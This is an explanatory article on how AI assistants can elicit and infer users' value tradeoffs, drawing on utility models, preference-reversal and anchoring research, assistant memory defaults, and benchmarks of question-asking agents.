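# Learning a person's value tradeoffs in conversation without manipulating them

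## What a value tradeoff is and how an assistant can learn one

A value tradeoff is how much of one value a person will give up for more of another, such as income for free time or candour for kindness. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini face these tradeoffs whenever they advise or act for someone. An assistant booking a flight must decide whether saving two hours is worth another $80, and one drafting a letter to a friend must decide how blunt to be. Users rarely state their tradeoffs. The assistant can ask about them or estimate them from what the user has written and done, but either way it takes part in the conversation it learns from.

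### Values, preferences and beliefs

A value is something a person treats as important across many situations, such as security, honesty or family. This definition follows the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic values is a standard reference in survey research. Schwartz (2022) describes values as desirable goals that each person ranks by importance and uses to judge actions, policies and other people. The European Social Survey (2023) gives the examples of obedience and honesty, which can matter at work, in sport, in politics or among strangers. Norms and attitudes are narrower and usually concern a specific action, object or situation.

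A preference is a ranking of one option over another in a particular situation. Someone who values security may prefer a permanent contract to freelance work this year but prefer freelancing in five years, when they have more savings, without valuing security any less. Engineers who build assistants use "preference" more loosely, for anything from a liking for short answers to a vegetarian diet.

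A belief, in the ordinary sense, is what a person takes to be true, for example that an employer will stick to the hours it advertises. Schwartz uses the word somewhat more broadly. *Understanding values*, the i2Insights post that carries the 2022 summary, calls values themselves a kind of belief bound up with feeling. An assistant needs to distinguish what someone cares about from what they think the facts are, because a choice depends on both and a mistaken belief can easily look like an unusual value.

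Schwartz writes that people are rarely conscious of their values in everyday decisions and become aware of them when an action would serve one value and harm another. So a user who cannot say in the abstract how much free time matters may be able to say much more when choosing between two real options. Schwartz's earlier *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which draws on findings from 82 countries, reports that most societal groups have similar average priorities but individuals differ substantially. The averages are therefore little help in learning one person's priorities.

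### The additive model

A ranking of values does not yet give a tradeoff. A woman who puts family above money may still work late on some evenings, and an adviser would need to know how many evenings and for how much. The simplest model that supplies an amount is additive:

U = w1·v1 + w2·v2

Here v1 and v2 are the amounts of two valued things that an option provides, and the weights w1 and w2 measure how much each value counts in a person's choice. U is the option's total score, and the model assumes that the person picks the option with the highest score.

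Suppose someone gives up x units of the first good and gains y units of the second. The loss lowers the score by w1·x and the gain raises it by w2·y, so the score stays the same when x/y = w2/w1, which is the rate of exchange. Only the ratio of the weights matters, because doubling both weights doubles every score without changing how the options rank. The ratio also depends on the units, so "time matters twice as much to me as money" has no definite meaning until the speaker says how much time and how much money.

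Mara, an invented job seeker, has two offers. Job A pays $90,000 a year for 50 hours a week, and Job B pays $75,000 for 38. Over a year of 46 working weeks, B pays $15,000 less and gives her 12 × 46 = 552 more free hours, so each extra hour costs her about $27. If the jobs differ in nothing else, she values a free hour at about $27 or more if she takes B, and at about $27 or less if she takes A.

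One choice therefore only bounds her rate of exchange, but further choices can narrow the range. Suppose a third employer offers $62,000 for 30 hours. Compared with B, that job pays $13,000 less and frees 368 hours, which is about $35 for each hour freed. If she turns it down and keeps B, and if her rate is the same at 30 hours as at 50, her rate is between $27 and $35 an hour.

Her average hourly wage is a poor substitute for this calculation because she is deciding whether to work the extra hours that job A requires. Those hours bring in only $27 each, while job A pays about $39 an hour on average and job B about $43.

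Mara's choice also depends on her beliefs. She may have heard from a former employee that A's working week is really 60 hours. Then she expects B to free 1,012 hours, at about $15 each, and choosing it shows only that an hour is worth at least $15 to her. An assistant that had read only the advertised hours would still put that minimum at $27, because it would mistake the effect of her belief about A's hours for evidence of how much she values her time.

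### What the model leaves out

A person's weights change with circumstances. A free hour may be worth more to Mara after the birth of a child and less when the rent is overdue. The timing of the hours may also matter, since twelve hours a week could mean a free Friday and a short Thursday, or scattered half-hours. A figure of $27 an hour from a choice between jobs is weak evidence that she would pay $27 to skip an hour's queue, but an assistant that carries notes from one task to the next can easily assume she would.

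People refuse some trades outright. Suppose job A involved selling loans that Mara considers predatory, and she would turn it down at $90,000 or at $900,000. In the additive model, a high enough salary outweighs any finite weight on honesty. Giving honesty an enormous weight does not fix this, because it would imply that she would sacrifice everything else for a trivial gain in honesty. It is better to model her refusal as a constraint that removes options before weighing the rest.

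Some values may also share no scale at all. Suppose Mara cannot rank job A, which offers the research she trained for, against job B, which is in the town where her sick father lives. If the jobs were tied, adding $500 to A's salary would break the tie, but she is as stuck as before. No fixed pair of weights produces that pattern. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. A sceptic can answer that Mara does have weights and is merely unsure of them. The disagreement matters in practice because more questions would help someone who is unsure, but might press someone with no common scale into naming a meaningless number.

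Even so, the model earns its place. It forces a vague remark about someone's priorities into a claim that a further choice could contradict.

### Asking and inferring

Explicit elicitation means learning preferences from what the user deliberately states in answers to questions, comparisons, ratings or written instructions. What the assistant learns depends on the form of the question. If it asks Mara how large a pay cut she would accept for twelve fewer hours a week and she answers $20,000, it learns that she would trade pay for free time at a rate of about $36 an hour. Her choice between two jobs would give only a bound on that rate. If she rates the importance of free time as six out of seven, the assistant learns that it matters to her but not how much pay she would give up for it. An instruction never to suggest weekend work gives a constraint.

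Implicit inference means estimating preferences from conversation, behaviour or stored history without asking. The assistant might notice that Mara has complained three times about missing her daughter's bedtime, or that she asked about B's holidays before its pay. From this it can guess, perhaps accurately, that she values free time highly. But to estimate how many dollars an hour of free time is worth to her, it has to assume how her complaints relate to money, which she hasn't told it.

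*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that adapt to individual users, makes the same distinction: users state explicit preferences directly, while the system infers implicit ones from behaviour and context. Explicit signals include corrections and ratings, and implicit signals include habits and the time a user takes to respond. According to the survey, explicit signals are often highly informative but scarce, which is the main reason developers frequently use behaviour as well.

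The systems that Xu and colleagues review store what they learn in different forms. Some use a reward vector, a list of numbers similar to the weights of the additive model. Others use an embedding, a longer list of numbers that a model learns in training and that a person cannot read as separate priorities. Still others use a description in ordinary language, which Mara could check and object to far more easily than an embedding.

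### What current assistants store by default

The large consumer assistants use both routes. For explicit elicitation, they mainly offer a settings box where the user can type standing instructions. ChatGPT applies the text to every chat, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes a similar box for Claude, and Gemini has one as well. These boxes start empty, so the user has to think of what to put in them.

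Memory takes no such effort because it is on by default for personal plans, free and paid, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. During a chat, Claude saves notes by topic on the user's work, the people in their life and how they like to communicate. By default it leaves out health, religion, politics and other sensitive subjects. This protects privacy but also omits much of what people refuse to trade. If Mara keeps the Sabbath, Claude won't save that by default, even though it rules out every job with Friday-evening shifts.

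ChatGPT's memory has come to rely less on explicit requests. The 2024 version depended on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip. The system that OpenAI's *Dreaming* introduced in June 2026 builds memory in the background from many conversations, without being asked. It can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Users can read and correct a summary of these memories, but it may not include everything that memory can use.

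Google's defaults depend on the feature and the place. When Google brought Gemini's use of past chats to all users in Canada, it switched the setting on by default. Under EU and UK data protection law, it relies on the user's consent for Memory (Google, *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, 2026). Users must opt in separately to connect Gmail, Photos or search history, according to Google's help page. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, reports that since November 2026 some users have also been able to edit a summary of what Gemini remembers, sorted into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. Sanglaji (2026), in *Make the switch*, describes a tool for importing preferences from another company's assistant. The user asks that assistant to summarise their preferences and pastes the reply into Gemini, which then receives the other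 assistant's inferences as if the user had stated them.

The examples in these documents are facts, tastes and constraints, and none is a rate of exchange. A note that Mara cares about work-life balance fits her taking B at $75,000, but it would fit equally well if B paid $50,000 and each free hour cost her $72. In practice, the assistant supplies the missing number when it answers. In one of OpenAI's own illustrations, a traveller prefers hotels with strong air conditioning, and ChatGPT's sample reply calls air conditioning "the hard gate" and the requirement "unusually strict". The stored notes may have justified that wording, but judging by OpenAI's description alone, the reply turned a preference into a condition that no saving on the room could outweigh.

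### Measuring by talking

Unlike a survey interviewer, who reads out a fixed question and records the answer, an assistant also gives advice, and what it has already concluded about the user affects what it says next. It could point out to Mara that 552 hours make 69 eight-hour days, or that $15,000 is a sixth of A's salary. Both statements are true and either might sway her, especially if she is only working out her rate of exchange as she talks.

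Suppose the assistant mentions the 69 days, Mara takes B, and a note goes into her memory profile, the stored notes that the assistant reads before it answers. The note, that she puts time ahead of money, is accurate as a record of her choice. But she may have valued a free hour at $30 all along, or at $20 until the conversation raised the figure. In both cases she chooses B, and an observer would infer the same $27 bound.

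Xu and colleagues describe the general cycle, in which the agent's estimate of the user's preferences shapes its actions, those actions shape later interactions, and the outcomes refine the estimate. They present this as a benefit because the agent gradually comes to fit its user. That is fair as long as the user's preferences don't change. If the agent's replies also change those preferences, the fit can improve because the user has changed, and the agent's records would look much the same as if it had learned the user's preferences better.

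Such influence is not wrong in itself. People go to an adviser partly to have their minds changed, and Mara may be glad that someone counted the days. Philosophers disagree about where influence becomes manipulation. An assistant cannot avoid the problem by asking nothing, because it would then act on its guess about her. Mara can correct a question she thinks is slanted far more easily than a guess she never sees.

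## How the way of asking shapes the answer

Mara can correct a slanted question only if she notices the slant. For more than fifty years, psychologists have studied questions that have no obvious slant and should be interchangeable, yet lead people to rank the same options differently.

### Procedure invariance

An assistant that tries to estimate Mara's weights assumes she has them before it asks. If she does, every sound way of asking should give the same ranking, an assumption called procedure invariance. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, compared it to weighing objects. A pan balance shows which of two objects is heavier, a sliding scale weighs each one separately, and both put the objects in the same order. Choosing between two jobs is like using the balance, and pricing or rating each job is like using the scale.

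Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews the experiments in which the two methods give conflicting results, and concludes that people often form their preferences while answering or choosing rather than retrieving ones they already had. A preference constructed this way can be sincere and carefully considered. But the method of asking is one of its causes, so a different method might have produced a different preference.

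### Choosing a bet and pricing a bet

The best-known evidence comes from experiments on gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered students pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. One bet in each pair was likely to win a modest sum, for example a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was less likely to win but paid more, for example a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Students picked the bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

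If the way of asking did not affect preferences (procedure invariance), a student who chose the safer bet would also price it higher. But 127 of the 173 students in the first experiment later priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safer bet. Indifference does not explain these reversals, because the students rated the strength of their preference for the bet they had chosen at almost 3 on average on a four-point scale, and their ratings were no lower for the choices they later reversed.

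Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who price an attractive bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. People choosing between bets have no such starting point. Their second experiment supports this explanation: across 49 pairs of bets, the relative size of the prizes helped predict which bet people priced higher but not which they chose, while the difference between the possible losses predicted only their choices.

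Lichtenstein and Slovic then took the experiment to the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, 1972). A professional dealer ran the game, and players bought chips with their own money. After a player named a price for a bet, a roulette wheel generated a counter-offer, and the player sold the bet only if the counter-offer was at least as high. Under this rule, players do best by naming what the bet is worth to them. Forty-four people, seven of them casino dealers, finished 53 games.

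| Experiment | People | Stakes | Chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot but priced the safer bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, selling prices | 173 students | imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 1971, buying prices | 66 students | imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 1971, selling prices | 14 students | real | 56% | 11% |
| Casino, favourable bets | 44 players | real | 81% | 10% |

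The casino players also faced bets that would lose money on average. On these bets the reversals ran in the opposite direction, as Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted. In 76% of the cases where players chose the long shot, they put the higher price on the safer bet. If they had named high prices merely because they enjoyed playing, the reversals should have weakened or vanished on these bets. This part of the evidence is less complete, because the analysis left out 182 of 530 pairs, mostly ones in which a player had treated one bet as worth having and the other as worth paying to avoid. The stakes were also modest, since nobody chose a chip worth more than 25 cents, although $5 chips were available.

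The reversals have replicated well, including in experiments by economists who were trying to get rid of them. Slovic describes how David Grether and Charles Plott set out in 1979 to discredit the finding. They listed thirteen possible objections, including that people behave oddly around psychologists, and designed experiments to address them, but the reversals persisted. They also persisted when the payoffs were larger, and in another economist's study they became only somewhat rarer when the money lay on a desk in front of the participants. Two later teams did eliminate them, in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

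In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman worked out where most of the inconsistency arises. They picked a sum of cash between the two prices a person had given, and asked the person to choose between the cash and each bet. Someone who prices a long shot at $6 but would rather have $5 in cash has overpriced it relative to their own choice. Overpriced long shots accounted for nearly two-thirds of the reversals. Only a tenth came from circular preferences, where a person prefers the first option to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Slovic points out that calling this overpricing does not mean that the choice is the true preference and the price a mistake.

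Their explanation is that a question requiring an answer in dollars draws attention to dollars. With non-cash prizes such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners, the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Reversals also occur without gambling. Given a choice between $1,600 in eighteen months and $2,500 in five years, 74% of people chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher cash price on the later one.

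Still, the prices people name can be steadier than their choices. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences ...*, which reports 22 studies, includes an experiment that offered people two macarons now or three in a week. Three was preferred by 43% of those who chose between the options and 76% of those who said what they would pay for each. When both deliveries were about a year away, 88% preferred three under either method. The delay therefore raised the share preferring three by 45 percentage points among those who chose and by 12 among those who named prices. The paper suggests that naming a price makes people think of what similar things cost elsewhere. If that is right, Mara might give a steady answer to a salary question because she knows what other people in her field earn, rather than because she knows what her evenings are worth to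 her.

### Choosing and matching

Matching means adjusting one feature of an option until that option is exactly as good as another. Slovic's review describes a road safety problem that Tversky, Sattath and Slovic used to compare matching with choice. One programme would save more lives than the other, at a higher cost for each life saved. When people were asked to choose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same problem with one of the four figures missing and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives.

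Tversky and colleagues concluded that the more important attribute counts for more in choice than in matching, which they called the prominence effect. In a choice, people can go by the attribute that matters most, while in matching they have to name an amount. Going by the most important attribute is easier than working out how much of one attribute to trade for another, and easier to defend to others and to themselves.

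The same pattern appeared in a range of other problems. In a later experiment that Slovic also worked on, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer, and 41% of them did both. Kahneman and Ilana Ritov found related reversals for other environmental measures. These studies come from a small circle of collaborators, and they are a weaker test of the effect than the attempts by sceptical economists to make the gambling reversals disappear.

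Suppose Mara cares most about free time. The assistant asks which offer she would take, and she picks B, so a free hour seems to be worth at least $27 to her. A week later it asks what salary would make B exactly as good as A, and she says $80,000. This answer implies that 552 free hours are worth $10,000 to her, or about $18 each, and that she should prefer A at B's actual salary of $75,000.

The assistant could also keep B's salary fixed and ask how many hours a week would make B as good as A. If she says 40, she is willing to give up $15,000 for 460 free hours a year, or about $33 an hour. All three answers are invented, but they differ in the direction the experiments would suggest. People tend to give more weight to pay when they answer in dollars and to time when they answer in hours, while in a straight choice they favour whichever they think is more important. The differences don't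 come from an arithmetic mistake, and her answers alone don't settle which rate is hers.

### How an arbitrary number can set the level

A number in a question can also affect the answer. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could lead to a real purchase. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

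Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a trackball, a cheaper accessory. They seemed to know which product they valued more without knowing how much they valued either. Ariely and colleagues call this coherent arbitrariness, because the overall level of the valuations is partly arbitrary but the valuations are sensible relative to one another.

The students might have known too little about the goods, so the next experiments used a harsh noise through headphones, which people could sample fully beforehand. People considered hearing it again for either 10 or 50 cents and then named the payment they would require. Those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 asked for 60. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises, in similar proportions. The two groups' prices did not converge over nine rounds with real payments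 and more of the noise.

The first number students considered also still affected their prices after they had considered others. In another experiment, 44 students priced three different noises, considering a new figure before each one. The figures were 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order. For the third noise, students who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents, and those who had started at 10 asked for 45, even though they had just considered 90.

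So a person's answers can be consistent without being accurate. An assistant could ask Mara a dozen salary questions and get answers that fit one rate of exchange perfectly, even though that rate depended on the first figure the assistant happened to mention.

Later evidence is mixed, and the threefold gap in keyboard prices is not typical. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the manipulation and found very weak effects on ordinary goods and none on lotteries. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe results on preferences as inconsistent, unlike the robust effects in classic tasks such as estimating a quantity.

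*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reviews research on judgments of all kinds, and its preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, reports a large average effect of 0.82 standard deviations. The effect was smaller, and sometimes absent, when the number was random. *Anchoring in Economics*, Maniadis's meta-analysis of 53 studies, covers only how much people would pay or accept. It found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported, and stronger when the number was not random. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* links financial incentives to weaker anchoring, but Maniadis found that they made no discernible difference.

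The result about random numbers matters most for an assistant. Mara has good reason to ignore her social security number when she thinks about her salary, but if an assistant asks whether she would take a $5,000 pay cut for a shorter week, she may reasonably suppose that $5,000 is a normal amount. In *It's education, not gender*, Beblo, Beninger and Markowsky (2017) found that people with less education and less labour market experience showed significantly more anchoring when they named a wage for a task. An assistant that advises first-time job seekers should therefore be especially careful about the figures it mentions.

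### The order of a person's own questions

Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed query theory in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007) to explain such effects. According to the theory, people decide what something is worth by silently asking themselves questions, one at a time. Earlier questions bring up more reasons than later ones, partly because attention fades and partly because the reasons already in mind make it harder to think of others. The situation influences which question people ask first.

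Johnson and colleagues tested the theory on the endowment effect, the tendency of owners to demand more for an object than buyers will pay for it. They asked people to list their thoughts while setting a price, and scored the order from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every reason for a higher value came first. Sellers scored 0.62 and buyers 0.26. These scores alone prove little, since people might settle on a price and then think of reasons to fit it. So the researchers told some participants which reasons to consider first. When sellers began with the reasons against owning the object, and buyers with the reasons for it, the gap between their prices shrank or disappeared.

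An assistant could affect Mara in the same way without mentioning a number. If it first asks what she would do with A's extra $15,000 and then what she would do with B's free hours, she may think of the rent, a deposit on a flat and her daughter's school trips, and have less to say about evenings at home. If it asks in the opposite order, she might talk about the evenings and have less to say about the rent. Giving each job equal space would not remove the effect, because one of them still has to come first.

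### Whether stable preferences lie underneath

Charles Plott, the economist who had tried with Grether to make the gambling reversals disappear, is one of the main critics of the view that these experiments show people making up their preferences. In 1996 he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis, which holds that people have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and a reason to take care before they can act on them. On this view, the answers of a student who has never priced a gamble are rough first attempts. The hypothesis would also explain why some markets eliminated reversals.

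Itamar Simonson, who had helped build the case for constructed preferences, later defended inherent ones in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008). Simonson argued that people can be disposed to like something they have never encountered, and that they find this out when they try it. In most experiments on construction, people make fine comparisons within a small set of options, where context affects answers most. Mara may be unable to say what a free Friday is worth to her, yet discover within a month of having Fridays off that she would hate to lose them. Even if she constructed her answer when asked about Fridays, she may already have been disposed to like or dislike having them off.

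A fairly direct way to test whether people discover their values or construct them is to give them different starting points at random and then let them gain experience. If they are discovering what they already want, the gap between the groups' answers should close. In the noise experiments of Ariely and colleagues, the gap persisted. When they ran auctions for the same noise, the bids within each group converged, but towards a level that still reflected the number the group had seen at the start. Becoming consistent is therefore not enough to show that someone has discovered what they want. But half an hour of unpleasant noise is limited experience, and Plott could fairly say that people learn more about jobs and houses by living with them.

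Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, take the middle position that people construct preferences when they are new to something and settle into stable ones with practice. They gave 84 students different kinds of practice with annoying sounds. Some students made easy choices, in which one sound was clearly the better deal, and others made hard choices that involved a tradeoff. All the students then made 45 more choices and rated the sounds. Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard choices settled preferences fastest. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because the total number of choices that contradicted the final ratings did not differ significantly between the groups they compared.

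The clearer result was that students who had practised on easy choices felt surer of their later preferences than those who had practised on hard ones, although they had no better grounds for it. In another experiment by the same researchers, 39 students chose among microwave ovens twelve times. The share of choices that contradicted the students' later ratings fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Even picking at random from three ovens would contradict the ratings only about two-thirds of the time.

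Hoeffler and Ariely also note that experience can change a preference as well as settle it. Many people start with light, sweet beers and come to prefer bitter ones. It would be odd to say they had preferred bitter beer all along.

### Which tradeoffs are likely to be firm

The two sides are easier to reconcile if a person's rate of exchange is a range rather than a single number. Ariely and colleagues suggest that someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. Outside that range, the decision is easy and the wording of the question hardly matters. Within it, an arbitrary number may be enough to settle the decision. The person then remembers that decision and makes later ones consistent with it.

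Mara would surely take B if it paid $89,000 and surely refuse it if it paid $30,000. Her ordering of similar things is probably firm too, such as preferring 38 hours to 50 for the same pay and the same work. Tradeoffs she has made many times and lived with are probably also firm, such as whether to pay for a taxi when she is late to collect her daughter. Her refusal to sell predatory loans works as a constraint, so there is no rate of exchange for a question to shift.

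Mara is much more likely to make up her mind on the spot about how many dollars a free hour is worth in a job she has never had. Slovic lists jobs, careers, homes and surgical treatments among the decisions in which people construct their preferences. These decisions are complex, often unfamiliar and too rare for much practice, and they are the ones people most want advice on. Hoeffler and Ariely's students became so confident after a run of easy choices that how sure Mara sounds is a poor guide to whether she already had a preference or is forming one as she answers.

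### Varying the frame

No way of asking about these tradeoffs is neutral. People give more weight to the main attribute when they choose between options and more weight to money when they answer in dollars, and any list of considerations has an order. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic accepted this in a 1993 paper about surveys that put a cash value on the environment. They argued that because a survey helps to build the values it reports, its designers should build them openly and carefully, like architects, instead of pretending to uncover existing values like archaeologists. A developer can at least find out how much a frame changes the answers, though whether choosing one can amount to manipulation is a separate question.

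A developer with many users can estimate the effect of wording as these experiments did, by randomly assigning people to different versions of a question and comparing their average answers. This is worth doing even for well-known effects, because some have proved hard to replicate. Besides anchoring on random numbers, one example is the attraction effect, in which adding an inferior option makes a similar but better one more popular. The macaron paper lists failed replications of this effect.

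The assistant can ask a single user about a tradeoff in two ways and compare the answers, but it has to allow for the user's memory of the first answer. If Mara has just said she would take B, she will probably name a matching salary that fits her choice, for the same reason that the noise prices were consistent with one another. Agreement between answers given close together is therefore weak evidence of a firm preference. Disagreement is more informative, and so is agreement between answers given some time apart and from different starting figures.

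Mara's two matching answers put a free hour at $18 and $33. If B paid $84,000, each free hour would cost her about $11, less than either answer, so the assistant could recommend B without knowing her exact rate. With a salary of $75,000, each free hour costs her $27, which is between her two answers. The assistant would then do better to show her that her answers disagree than to average them and call the result her preference.

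## Asking: which question, and whether to ask at all

Mara's two matching answers valued a free hour at $18 and $33, so the assistant can't infer her weights directly from what she says. It can still treat each answer as evidence about them, though some answers are more reliable than others. It then has to decide which question it would learn the most from, and whether the answer would be worth the trouble of asking.

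### Choosing the most informative question

The assistant starts with several hypotheses rather than a single estimate. Suppose it considers that a free hour could be worth $15, $25, $35 or $45 to Mara, and gives each figure a probability of 25%. The usual measure of its uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

The sum runs over the hypotheses, and p is the probability of each. Entropy is zero when one hypothesis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For the four figures it is 2 bits. The expected information gain (EIG) of a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy left after the answer:

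EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ p(y) · H(θ | y)

Here q is the question, θ is Mara's rate of exchange, and y is a possible answer, weighted by its probability p(y).

Asking Mara to choose between jobs A and B amounts to asking whether a free hour is worth more than $27 to her. If her answer is sure to match her rate, it rules out two of the four possible rates, so the question provides 1 bit of information. A choice that priced free time at $40 an hour would separate only the $45 rate from the other three, and would provide 0.81 bits on average. Asking whether she likes having free time would provide no information, because she would say yes at all four rates.

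Real answers are less dependable. If Mara's answer matches her rate only 85% of the time, the choice between A and B gains 0.39 bits. Suppose she picks B. The assistant multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the chance that she would pick B if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The $35 and $45 hypotheses rise to 42.5% each, and the other two fall to 7.5% each. The $40 question is now the more informative one. The assistant repeats this cycle until it reaches a limit on questions, is confident enough, or finds that no question is worth asking.

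*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) showed that a language model can supply the hypotheses, the candidate questions and the likely answers. The paper illustrates the method with a game of guessing a famous person. Asking whether the person is European gains 0.80 bits of information, because the question splits the candidates about evenly and has a clear answer for each. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal gains 0.01 bits, because the answer would be hard to predict even for someone who knew who the person was. Similarly, the answer to "How much does work-life balance matter to you?" would be hard to predict even for someone who knew the person's tradeoffs.

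In games of 20 Questions, the method raised the success rate by an average of 37 percentage points over simply telling the model to ask good questions. GPT-4o identified 93 of 100 animals with the full method, but only 25 when hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers were not discarded. Discarding hypotheses is riskier with a person. No single rate fits both $18 and $33, so a strict filter would discard every hypothesis about Mara.

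One answer can also help predict preferences that nobody asked about. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, used complete profiles to learn which preferences tend to go together. People who want detailed explanations, for example, often want worked examples too. After five questions, their system predicted the whole profile, and the resulting replies scored 80.8% for fit with simulated users' preferences. A model trained by trial and error to ask questions scored 68.5%. Most of the gain came from the learned correlations, while choosing questions adaptively reduced the number needed by about one per conversation. The drawback is that most of the profile is inferred from patterns in other people's answers. These preferences concerned how to explain things, and it is an open question whether people's tradeoffs between values are as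 closely correlated.

### Open questions, comparisons, edge cases and instructions

Information gain ranks questions that have already been written. Older systems mostly picked examples from a fixed pool for people to label. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) proposed letting a language model write its own questions, which they called generative active task elicitation. They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the conversation so far, and told it to ask something informative but easy to answer. One version asked open questions, another asked yes-or-no questions, and a third invented edge cases for people to judge.

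The experiment had 388 participants and covered three subjects: which online articles someone would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Each person spent up to five minutes with one method. Some wrote a paragraph of instructions instead of answering questions, and in the article task others labelled existing articles. Afterwards the participants judged new cases, and the researchers scored the model by the probability it assigned to each person's actual judgment.

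The model's questions improved its predictions in all three subjects, although for email addresses only the edge cases produced a significant improvement. The questions beat written instructions in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than instructions in every subject, though the difference was not significant for the loaf of bread. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less.

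Li and colleagues also checked whether talking to the model had changed people's judgments. About the same share of people said yes to each test case whether they had answered questions or written instructions. This makes a large shift in one direction less likely. But each method had only 20 to 30 people per subject, and comparing group shares would not reveal individual changes that cancelled out.

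The email task showed a weakness of standing instructions. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, and later accepted one ending in .edu. People write instructions before they see the cases, so they leave out exceptions they would recognise at once. Asking about edge cases reveals these exceptions. If Mara has told the assistant never to suggest weekend work, it could ask about a job with one Saturday a year to learn whether she meant a constraint or a strong preference.

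Li and colleagues did not test paired comparisons, which are the most direct way to bound a rate of exchange. But a comparison covers only the attributes its author thought to include, and the prominence effect can skew the answer. Open questions give no rate, but they can reveal that Mara's father is ill or that she won't sell predatory loans. So it makes sense to start with open questions, use comparisons once the main values are known, and keep edge cases for testing apparent rules.

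Two transcripts in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) show what can happen when an assistant narrows its questions too early. A simulated traveller to Mumbai avoids spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisine, then restaurant type, then dietary restrictions, and uncovered this preference with its third question. Qwen2.5-7B asked about cuisine, then regions, regional dishes and festivals, and uncovered it with its fifth.

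### How well models ask

People leave much unsaid until someone asks. In 11,348 conversations in which one person recommended films to another, users volunteered 36% of their first requirements about genre, era or origin, gave 52% in answer to a question, and gave 12% only after a suggestion. *τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) cites these figures and tests whether AI agents ask. The agent must find a suitable book among 20,000 for a simulated user. The request stays the same, but the user may volunteer every requirement, give most of them only when asked, or never state some of them.

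Four agents succeeded in 98% of trials on average when the user volunteered everything, 76% when they had to ask, and 28% when some requirements stayed hidden. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strongest model tested, almost never failed when the user volunteered everything but succeeded in fewer than half the trials that required questions. In 40–49% of those trials, it got no further information from the user. Adding an instruction to ask about unstated requirements before recommending raised GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate by 59 percentage points and brought every agent to at least 93%, so the models were able to ask but often didn't unless told to.

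When a requirement was hidden, the user would say "I'd rather not say" and then accept or reject the books the agent proposed. In 78% of failures, the agent recommended a book it had never proposed. A simple script that used each rejection to rule out possible requirements solved 43 of 45 such tasks. Agents told to propose a book first, and to treat a refusal as a sign of a requirement, succeeded in 71–83% of trials. Mara might likewise prefer not to discuss religion, but an assistant could still learn from her reaction to a sample rota that Friday evenings won't work.

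More questions don't guarantee better results. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, simulated shoppers who could state some preferences only after seeing examples or an explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when it had the full list of preferences, but shoppers ended up with the right item only 28% of the time after a conversation of up to five turns. No model exceeded 56% in any product category. GPT-5.2 typically asked nine questions, and used about a fifth of them to confirm what shoppers had already said. Bose and colleagues cite a result from another benchmark, PrefDisco, in which 29% of attempts to elicit preferences led to a reply that fit the user worse than a generic one.

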